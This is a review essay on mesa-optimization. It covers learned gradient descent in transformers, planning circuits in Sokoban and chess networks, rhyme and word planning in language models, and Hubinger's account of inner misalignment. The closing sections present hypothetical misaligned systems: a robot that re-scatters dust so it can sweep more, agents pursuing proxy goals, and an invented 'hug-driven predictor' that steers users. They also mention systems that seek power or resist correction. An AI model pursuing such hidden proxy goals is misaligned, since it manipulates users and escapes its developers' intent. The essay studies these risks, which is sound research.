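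The network did worse than ordinary regression because its first layer pairs all neighboring items, including ones that don't belong together. If the rule is "multiply by 3" and the list is 1, 3, 2, 6, the correct pairs are 1→3 and 2→6, but the network also fits 3→2. These false pairs sometimes made the error rise briefly before it fell, which also happens in large language models. Adding a specially trained separator token after each answer greatly improved the results.

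In Hubinger's terms, this is a small, harmless example of a proxy goal. Fitting every pair of neighbors worked throughout training. On the new task the network kept doing it competently, which made its predictions worse.

### Fitting a rule or copying a match

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had already offered another explanation of in-context learning, based on a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a story mentions "Anna Petrova" and later has "Anna" again. The first head records at "Petrova" that the previous token was "Anna". At the second "Anna", the other head, called an induction head, finds a position with that record and raises the probability of the token there, "Petrova". The paper argues that such heads also play a major part in more general in-context learning, including in large models.

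Both accounts begin by pairing neighbors, but they differ in what the network does with the pairs. For sequences of numbers, an induction head would find past items similar to the current one and average whatever followed them:

prediction = Σ sᵢ₊₁ × softmax(β sᵢ · sₜ)

A large β puts nearly all the weight on the best match. For the sequence 2, 1, 0.5, the prediction is a weighted average of 1 and 0.5, the numbers that followed earlier ones. With β = 1, it is about 0.81, and no β can bring it below 0.5. The fitted model predicts 0.25 because it has estimated a rule and can apply it to a new value.

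Von Oswald and colleagues compared the two methods while increasing the number of entries in each item and lengthening the context in proportion. The matching method's error grew, because close matches become rare when items can differ in many ways. The fitted linear model's error hardly changed.

They then examined which method the trained transformers resembled. Close matching needs strongly nonlinear softmax attention, while the gradient steps need only linear attention. When they replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy its outputs, the loss barely changed for items with many entries, except when they replaced the first layer. This is consistent with the first layer copying neighbors into pairs and later layers fitting a model to those pairs.

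The result is convincing for these networks, but the task favored fitting a linear rule, since such a rule generated the simplest sequences. No linear rule connects "Anna" to "Petrova", so copying is a sensible way to predict a surname. Language models also seem to have more than one mechanism for learning from context. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. It found that induction heads were distinct from the heads that carry a compact representation of the task, although the two kinds were correlated.

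### When training provably reaches gradient descent

A network's final weights don't show whether training on other data would reliably produce them. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) answered this question mathematically for one layer of linear attention in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. In their sequences, each item is the previous one multiplied by a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries all have size 1, so an item's entries never change in size. They assumed that training starts from weights with a convenient diagonal pattern and moves in infinitely small steps.

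They proved that if the first item's distribution meets a symmetry condition, training converges to exactly one step of gradient descent, starting from zero, on the inner squared error. The condition is met if the item's entries are independent and have the same distribution with a mean of zero, as long as certain averages are finite.

A network can reach this solution and still predict badly. When the first item comes from a normal distribution, the layer's prediction is on average only one fifth of the true next item, however long the context. The cause is again the fixed step size. For an entry that starts at x, the ideal step size is 1/x² (once the layer averages over the pairs), which differs from sequence to sequence. The layer has to settle on one size for all of them, and with long training sequences the size that minimizes the squared error is

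E[x⁴] / E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²)

where σ² is the variance of x. Large values of x dominate these averages and push the step size down. The average of x² is σ², so the average prediction is σ²/(5σ²), or one fifth of the correct value. The layer predicts perfectly if every sequence has the same ideal step size, for instance if the first item always has a single nonzero entry of fixed size.

Zheng and colleagues also proved that training does not arrive at plain gradient descent on this loss if every sequence starts with a list of ones, which breaks the symmetry condition. In their simulations of this case, the layer learned something like a gradient step that first rescales and mixes the inputs. In other simulations, training started from ordinary random weights and the diagonal structure still held, which suggests that the assumption about starting weights isn't too restrictive. The theorem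 covers only one linear layer. The multi-layer experiments show that deeper networks can overcome the problem with the step size, but there is no comparable proof that training will lead to that solution.

### Building the optimizer into the network

If trained transformers use many layers to approximate the best linear fit, a network with a layer that computes it directly should need fewer layers. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer in their original study and called it the mesa-layer. At each position, it finds the matrix Φ that best maps all the keys so far to their values, subject to a penalty on large entries, and applies Φ to the query. On all three kinds of simulated system, a network with one standard attention layer followed by one mesa-layer predicted better than seven-layer transformers.

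The original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one position at a time, which made training on text very slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that can train on many positions in parallel. It finds the best fit with the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a rough solution and improves it over repeated rounds. The researchers trained language models with up to 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text, and trained standard transformers on the same data for comparison.

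| Task (accuracy of the 1-billion-weight models) | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that depends on long contexts | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Recalling information from the input | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 10.1% | 7.0% |

MesaNet and the transformer predicted text about equally well overall, but MesaNet did better early in a sequence and the transformer did better later. This is partly because a transformer can look back at every earlier token, while MesaNet compresses the past into a fixed-size memory. MesaNet also beat most earlier designs with fixed-size memory. Letting the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough cut the average number of rounds from 30 to about 9 with no loss in performance, so the network can do more optimization on passages that need it.

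MesaNet shows that fitting small linear models to the context helps to predict real text. It is weaker evidence about what training would produce on its own, because engineers wrote the solver, much as the designers of TreeQN built in a look-ahead search. Training set only what the solver fits, by shaping the keys and values, so von Oswald and colleagues note in *MesaNet* that training discovers the inner objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". In the 2023 experiments with standard transformers, training had to produce both the objectives and the optimizers.

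### Tests on language models

A language model may improve with more examples without running gradient descent. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that next-token training makes models adapt to their context whenever the training sequences come from different sources, because the context helps reveal the source. Suppose half the sequences record a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. After a single head, the best prediction for the next toss rises from 50% heads to 82%. A network could make this prediction using Bayes' rule or a stored table, without computing a gradient.

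Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared putting examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt with training the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods changed its output probabilities differently. The order of the examples also mattered much more in the prompt than in training, and it makes no difference to a gradient step on a whole batch.

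They also examined an earlier construction by von Oswald and colleagues for regression tasks, which Proposition 1 extends to sequence prediction. That construction requires some weight matrices to be almost entirely zeros, and LLaMA's are not. This is a weaker objection, because a network could perform the same calculation with few zeros if it stored its information in different coordinates. The results on behavior are strong evidence against the idea that learning from a prompt is equivalent to training the language model, or a large part of it, on the same examples, but weaker evidence against a small inner model somewhere in the network. Stacked attention layers could be sensitive to order even if each one performs a gradient step, because early positions can't see later ones.

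Another sign of gradient descent is that bigger errors cause bigger updates. English speakers can say "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and most verbs lean toward one form. Zhou, Frank and McCoy reported in 2025 that language models tend to reuse a form they have just read, and that this tendency is stronger when the form was surprising for the verb it appeared with. Learning from errors would produce this effect, but other methods of learning also respond more to surprises.

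Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, then looked for the mechanism in Llama models. They recorded the model's activations at the verb after it had read several sentences of one form, averaged them, and added the average to a fresh run without those sentences. From the middle layers onward, this made the model prefer that form, but surprising combinations no longer had a stronger effect. The method had therefore not reproduced the error-driven effect and had captured only part of what the model does. The averages did contain information about how surprising the form had been, and when the researchers edited that information, the model's preferences changed by graded amounts.

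Zhou and colleagues suggest that the missing part may work more like a temporary change to the network's computation than an addition to its internal numbers. They cite *Learning without training* (2025), which describes the effect of a prompt partly as an implicit update to the weights that follow attention, meaning that the network responds as if those weights had changed, although their stored values stay the same.

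A simpler comparison slightly favors matching over gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B between 1 and 30 labeled examples and asked them to classify new texts. They gave the same examples to two simple classifiers, one that takes a vote among the nearest examples and one trained by gradient descent. When the examples were relevant, the language models' answers mostly agreed with both classifiers, and agreed slightly more often with the vote. When the examples were less relevant, the language models relied more on their earlier training. With ten examples from a set of film reviews, the language models were right at least 90% of the time, against 72% and 73% for the classifiers. The test is coarse, because the vote picked the most common label among the examples in the prompt, and many mechanisms would usually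 agree with that.

Transformers trained for regression have also produced negative results. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that transformers that had learned to fit linear rules from examples failed when the kind of prompt changed. A network that computed the best linear fit should have still succeeded, so the failure suggests that these transformers had partly memorized features of their training distribution. This is evidence against exact fitting, but it doesn't fully rule out gradient descent. A layer that performs gradient descent with a fixed step size fails on 4, 2, 1 after succeeding on 2, 1, 0.5, because training has tuned its step to a particular range of inputs.

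The evidence from language models is therefore mixed, and the models probably use several methods to learn from their prompts. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models trained on real text, which combined general pattern matching with a dependence on the statistics of particular patterns. Nobody has shown that large language models learn from their prompts mainly by gradient descent on an inner loss.

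### Learning a procedure for causal questions

Next-token training can also produce procedures that are not obviously optimization. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer on text about structural causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some quantities depend on others. Suppose Y = 2X + U, where U is an unobserved influence, and that X was 1 and Y was 3. Answering a counterfactual question, such as what Y would have been if X had been 3, requires working out from what happened that U was 1, changing X to 3, and recalculating Y, which gives 7.

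For some causal models, the training text described the results of interventions, in which someone sets a quantity to a chosen value, but contained no counterfactual examples. The network still answered counterfactual questions about these models, so it must have combined what it had learned about them with a general procedure learned from others. The researchers could also read the causal model from the network's internal numbers, and editing those numbers changed its answers as expected.

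The study is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce an internal model of how something works and a reusable procedure for drawing conclusions from that model. But the procedure could be a fixed calculation, like the one for Y, that doesn't compare candidate answers against a criterion. A network can therefore reason about what would happen under different actions without preferring any of the outcomes.

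### An optimizer with no aims in the world

In von Oswald and colleagues' networks, the learned algorithm searches over values of Φ, and its inner criterion is prediction error on items already in the input. The network's outputs can't change those items, so they can't improve the score. A value of Φ scores well by describing the sequence accurately, so the search does not favor predictions that would make later items easier to predict. The algorithm also starts again with each new sequence, so it carries no particular Φ from one input to the next.

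Some researchers consider this strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are real, because the network learned during training to run gradient descent, which is an optimization algorithm. They argue that it counts as an optimizer even though it has no aims in the world, since the ordinary training algorithm has none either and everyone calls that an optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs", and add that mesa-optimization needs more study outside controlled settings.

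Others reply that the term "mesa-optimizer" implies more than the result supports. Most worries about mesa-optimizers concern systems that judge their outputs by the effects they would have, and might therefore seek power or resist correction. Minimizing a squared error over a list of numbers doesn't involve considering such effects.

A more technical objection is that Hubinger's definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The attention layer in the worked example never computes a loss or takes a derivative. It evaluates one fixed formula that happens to equal a gradient step on squared error. If the loss were the absolute error, each pair would contribute only the sign of its error, and one step of 0.2 would move Φ to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Nobody could make the layer do this by replacing its objective, because it doesn't store one separately. Critics add that if any formula that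 matches a step toward some goal counts as an optimizer, then so does almost any program, since one can always invent a function that its behavior maximizes.

Defenders can answer that it isn't clear how much of a circuit could change before it became a different circuit instead of the same optimizer with a new target. For example, a network might switch between squared and absolute error depending on its prompt, or contain one internal number that selects the loss.

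The technical objection seems right about a single layer, which takes one step by a fixed formula and doesn't compare alternatives. It is weaker for deeper networks, where successive layers bring the prediction closer to the best fit, but they also have squared error built into their arithmetic. Calling these networks mesa-optimizers is reasonable if the term covers any learned optimization algorithm, but they are a poor model of a system that could use the same machinery to pursue different goals.

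The result matters most because it shows that gradient descent can find an optimization algorithm in a network's weights when one is useful for the task. It was reasonable before these experiments to think such an algorithm was too elaborate or inefficient for training to find, but that is no longer a good general argument. The task here was to describe a sequence accurately, though, and the algorithm that training found does only that.

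## Planning found inside trained networks

The learned gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' transformers fits a description to data, while a planner chooses among actions based on what they would lead to. The clearest known case of learned planning is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

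### A network that builds paths

The network learned from reward alone. It got 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its designers gave it a memory laid out like the board and three layers that run three times before each move, but no planner and no model of what each move does.

The network's behavior had already suggested that it planned. Giving it extra computation, by showing it the opening position ten times before it could move, raised its solve rate by 4.7%. But a network that had only learned a large set of rules might also benefit from extra computation, so researchers examined its internals.

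In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) counted a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first trained linear probes to read, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The probes' outputs, drawn on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the routes changed before the agent acted, for instance from an obvious route that was blocked to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

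The researchers then edited the network's plans. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they changed the network's internal numbers along the directions the probes had found, to make the long route the plan. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits based on random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

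Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design and found they could read its plans without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. They call 59 of the channels "path channels". In a path channel for pushing boxes right, a high number at a square means a box on that square will go right. If two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, a separate long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

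Suppose a target lies below and to the right of a box, and the box can reach it by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network starts by marking a few squares next to the box and the target. Small patterns of weights, the same at every square, then extend these marks into paths step by step, forward from the box and backward from the target. Some patterns extend a path straight ahead and others turn it. The patterns that extend it straight ahead are stronger, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

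Both routes are briefly active. But the channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so the slightly stronger route soon shuts off the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

Obstacles produce negative numbers, and the weights that lengthen a path also carry these numbers back along it. This erases the blocked stretch and lets another path grow from an earlier fork. In one test level, a path growing backward from the target turned at one wall and ran into another. The negative numbers spread back to the fork, and the path then took the other branch and reached the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

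Two further experiments tested whether the network depends on these channels:

- The researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current view of the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just a matter of numbers, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.
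- They rewrote the channels for box and agent movement to indicate a different move from the one the network was about to make. The agent made the new move 88.1% of the time.

The researchers also understood the mechanism well enough to extend it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied the path-lengthening weights by 1.4.

### How close the Sokoban network comes to an optimizer

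The Sokoban network meets most of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. It has several options, in the form of competing routes that are active at once, and it compares them when one route suppresses another. The criterion is activation strength, which targets raise and obstacles lower. Taufeeque and colleagues regard this strength as a learned estimate of how good each move is, and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

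The represented criterion is the most debatable part. The same numbers hold both the plan and its score, and no separate part of the network evaluates finished plans. The activations also don't represent the 0.1-point penalty for each step. The network usually takes short routes because it chooses the first route to connect a box to a target, and short routes tend to connect sooner. This rule is a small, harmless proxy for choosing the route with the lowest total penalty, and the researchers exploited it to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

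Even so, this is a much stronger case of a learned optimizer than a layer that computes one fixed formula. The network generates alternatives, rejects those that fail and acts on one that remains, and researchers can predictably change its behavior by intervening at each stage. It seems fair to call it a mesa-optimizer, as long as the term doesn't imply a general ability to plan. Its criterion covers boxes, targets and walls, and there is no evidence that it could use the same machinery for anything else.

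The network's design also made this algorithm unusually easy to learn. Its layers repeat and its memory lasts from one move to the next, so a single set of path-lengthening weights can build a route of many squares, where a standard transformer would need near-copies of those weights. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network trained on Sokoban, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

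### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a network suggests moves and a hand-written tree search examines them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. On its own, the network picks each move in one forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine what it computes at each square.

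"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

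The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the real position but replaced the numbers it computed for one square in one layer with those from a run on a slightly altered position. Patching the square where the third move lands had a large effect in the middle layers. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

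One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single attention weight in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, was enough to lower a 50% probability to below about 18%. A probe could also read the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

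These experiments followed one line of play at a time, and looking ahead along a single line does not amount to search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of around one half. Patching the square where one line's third move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the later consequences of both lines affect the choice. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the effects weakened with distance.

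The chess network therefore seems to represent several possible lines and compare them in some way, at least in sharp tactical positions. Neither study found an internal score by which the network ranks the lines, so the criterion is harder to identify. Cruz acknowledges that the behavior could be sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning. The look-ahead also depends heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and it matters more when checkmate is near.

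### Correct solutions that never reach the output

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined what happens to the results of this look-ahead by working out, for each layer, which move the same network would play if its computation stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but no longer did by the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network finally chose a quiet move in 68.3%. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

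When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles, they found that the look-ahead still worked. The patterns of influence were the same, and probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the style of play changed across the layers. Early and middle layers tended to favor attack, while late layers increasingly favored safety. When the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

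With the intervention, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000, but it failed 129 that it had previously got right. The final layer does strengthen the network, raising its rating from 1,670 to 2,268 in a tournament between versions cut off at different depths. The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

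A faulty training objective doesn't explain why the network lost the solutions. The network had learned to match how often a tree search visits each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The loss would therefore have favored the solutions if these positions had come up in training.

Finding a search algorithm inside a network therefore isn't enough to predict what the network will do, because its output may also depend on heuristics that bypass the search and can override its result. Someone who predicted the network's move from its look-ahead would have been wrong on every forgotten puzzle. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the network failed to compute the right one.

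### Decoding a future word and showing that it matters

A language model writes one token at a time, so a plan for later text would have to exist in its activations before the words appear. The easiest way to look for one is to train a probe to predict later tokens from those activations. However, a probe can succeed even when the model isn't planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 needs only the last number to produce the next, yet a probe could probably predict several numbers ahead. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

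Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, proposed two causal tests for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit. They count a model as planning only if it passes both tests.

When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This example would pass the first test but fail the second, because the representation doesn't affect the word in between. The model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

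In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", even though "an" is right only because of the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences like this to five publicly available Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a". The 4-billion and 8-billion models did progressively better, but only the 14-billion model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

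To see how the larger models did this, the researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reproduce part of a layer's computation. A transcoder does this with features that are mostly inactive and ideally stand for one concept each. At the word "is", features for "accountant" were already active and strengthened other features that promote "an". When the researchers switched the "accountant" features off, the probability of "an" fell. In sentences where a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the corresponding features five times as strong raised the probability of "an" considerably, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features didn't help.

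A simpler explanation is that "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. The researchers tested this by holding all other features fixed while changing the "accountant" ones. The effect on "an" became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate steps. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for a second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. Models below 14 billion weights could often work out the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

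These results are good evidence of planning, but over a very short distance. The model has already selected a word and adjusts the one just before it.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test planning over a whole line, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes and makes sense. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

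When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often rewriting the whole line to do so. In a poem about moonlight, for example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a lone white rabbit. These results pass both of Hanna and Ameisen's tests.

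Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in around 40% of cases, so these models do some forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, these lines should have led to it more easily than the original lines did, but there was almost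 no difference.

The models seem to write most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme, then look back at the first line near the end. The larger models showed a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the phrase "in the night". The researchers think these may be the beginnings of longer-range planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the results of probes and interventions at the line break in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the first word of the new line. The probe results alone would suggest that all three models plan at the line break.

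They then replaced the internal numbers at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme accordingly, in up to 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Its rhyme depended on the numbers at the last word of the first line in early layers, and on those at the line break from around layer 30. Five attention heads transferred most of the rhyme information between the two positions. In the other models, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line throughout, even though the probes had found the same information at the line break. Attention may have copied it there without any later step using it.

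| Model | Coming rhyme is readable at the line break | Intervening there changes the rhyme | Planned word shapes the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in about half of poems | 70% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Up to 63% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never | Not tested |

Size alone doesn't explain these differences, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the main interventions, so the exact rate for Gemma is uncertain, but the contrast with the other two is clear. Their result for Qwen also fits Hanna and Ameisen's account of a model that retrieves the rhyme from earlier text when producing the rhyming word.

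### Planning a word without searching for it

None of the language model results meets the definition of an optimizer as well as the Sokoban network does. In the "accountant" example, the model plans one word and adjusts its text to fit, but there is no evidence that it considered other words or compared them to choose this one.

The couplet about the carrot comes closer, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found broader signs that models keep alternatives available. They compressed models' internal states into short codes and measured how much information these codes shared with the states for different continuations. The states held information about correct continuations that the model didn't go on to write. But like a probe, this statistical measure can't show that the model weighed the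 alternatives against one another.

The criterion for choosing among candidates is the least clear part. A good last word for the couplet has to rhyme and fit the meaning, and both requirements come from the preceding text. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the sound of "grab it" activates the candidates, but they didn't find a separate score that ranks them. Several associations could together favor "rabbit" without any search. Hanna and Ameisen also found that Qwen-3 uses different circuits to choose articles and to write couplets, which suggests separate skills rather than one planner that can serve many goals.

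### How training affects the pressure to plan

The most complete evidence of planning comes from a network trained on reward to play Sokoban. This is the only game in which researchers have traced how a network builds competing plans, abandons the blocked ones and chooses among the rest using a learned estimate of their value. Nobody has shown all of this in a network trained only to predict text.

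The chess network is an intermediate case. It is part of a system built to win games, but it learned to choose moves by predicting the output of a tree search, with the same cross-entropy loss that language models use. This supports the idea that training a network to predict a planner can produce some of the planner's methods, but the training data was far more concentrated on planning than ordinary text is. The language models don't isolate the effect of next-token training either, because the Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had been through instruction training and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a finished commercial product.

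Next-token training gives a model some incentive to anticipate words like "accountant", but only to predict what someone else wrote. When the model writes its own text, the same features can work as a plan, because the words they favor become part of the text.

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that reward may create a stronger pressure to plan than pretraining does. In pretraining, the document supplies "an" even if the model predicted "a". A model that writes "a" in its own output has to continue from there, either with bad grammar or with a different word, and may lose the reward for the whole answer. Researchers could test this hypothesis by applying the same interventions to one model before and after reinforcement learning.

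## How a mesa-objective could differ from the loss: a drive to make humans hug

The Sokoban network ranked its options by a criterion that suited its reward well. But a training algorithm scores only what a network does, not the criterion behind it, so a network can score well while ranking its options by something other than the loss or reward.

### Two selections, one inside the other

Hubinger and colleagues express this with two formulas:

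θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for the policy those weights produce. "Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value, and E is an average over the situations that come up. In next-token training, O_base is the loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.

The lower formula describes the network, which picks the policy that does best on the mesa-objective its weights encode. The upper formula describes training, which picks the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. O_mesa doesn't appear in the upper formula, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior throughout training score equally well on the base objective.

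The formulas assume that both selections find the best option, but real training does not find it. If two objectives are tied, gradient descent may well favor the one that is easier to learn, which may not be the one the developers intended.

In the red-door example, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both earn a reward of 1,000 over 1,000 training mazes. The tie breaks in 1,000 new mazes with blue doors and stray red objects, where the door-seeking agent still earns 1,000 and the red-seeking agent earns nothing, although it navigates just as well. If even ten of the training mazes had been like the new ones, the red-seeking agent would have earned only 990, and that difference could have pushed training toward the door-seeking agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals produce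 the same behavior in training but not outside it.

Sometimes the ambiguity remains even though the training data show what is rewarded. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward comes when the lamp lights up, so an observer could work out that the reward depends on the lamp, not the button. But a network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can and earn the same reward.

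### Proxies, approximations and lucky mistakes

Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways a mesa-objective can match the base objective in training without being the same. Most of their examples involve cleaning robots.

In proxy alignment, the network pursues something that is correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a robot might try to sweep as many dusty floors as possible. It scores well because this cleans the floors. But if it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do that so it can sweep more. Another robot might try to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. This also cleans floors, but if the robot discovers the soil in a potted plant, it will vacuum that up instead.

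In approximate alignment, the network can't represent the base objective exactly, so it learns a close approximation. For example, a robot with only a crude visual measure of cleanliness might keep scrubbing a clean gray carpet.

In suboptimality alignment, a system with a bad objective behaves well because of a mistake. Suppose a robot's objective is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans well because it wrongly predicts that vacuuming destroys dirt. If it later learns to predict the world more accurately, it will stop cleaning, so in this case becoming more capable makes its behavior worse.

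One reason to expect proxies in particular is that they can save computation when the network runs, because training has already selected for something that tends to serve the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing a toe, the child would have to reason that the injury might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than reacting to pain. A proxy can also be simpler to encode. Finally, when the training data leave the objective ambiguous, many objectives besides the intended one fit the data.

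These arguments apply better to reinforcement learning on long tasks than to next-token training. Stubbing a toe affects how many descendants a child will have only through a long chain of events, and a coding agent's first command may come hundreds of steps before its reward. But a next-token predictor's output determines its loss immediately. With no long chain of consequences to work out, the predictor would save much less computation by using a proxy.

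### The hug-driven predictor

The hug-driven predictor is invented, but next-token training might produce one in four steps:

1. The network learns to track how close a scene is to affection, because this helps it predict what people do and say.
2. A circuit starts to use that measure to choose among possible continuations.
3. On the training text, the circuit's choices agree with good prediction, so training keeps it.
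4. People then use the model, its words reach them, and the same circuit steers them toward hugs.

An internal measure of affection would help a language model with many next-token predictions. For example, "hugged" is a likely next word after "She saw her sister at the gate, ran to her and", but a very unlikely one in a letter about a tax audit. Stanford's Luo Lab notes that emotions provide "a compact vocabulary for describing situations, feelings, and human behaviors".

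There is direct evidence for something close to this. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), each representation becomes active when the model reads about a character who shows that emotion. When a user writes "Everything is just terrible right now", the representation for "loving" is active before and during the model's sympathetic reply.

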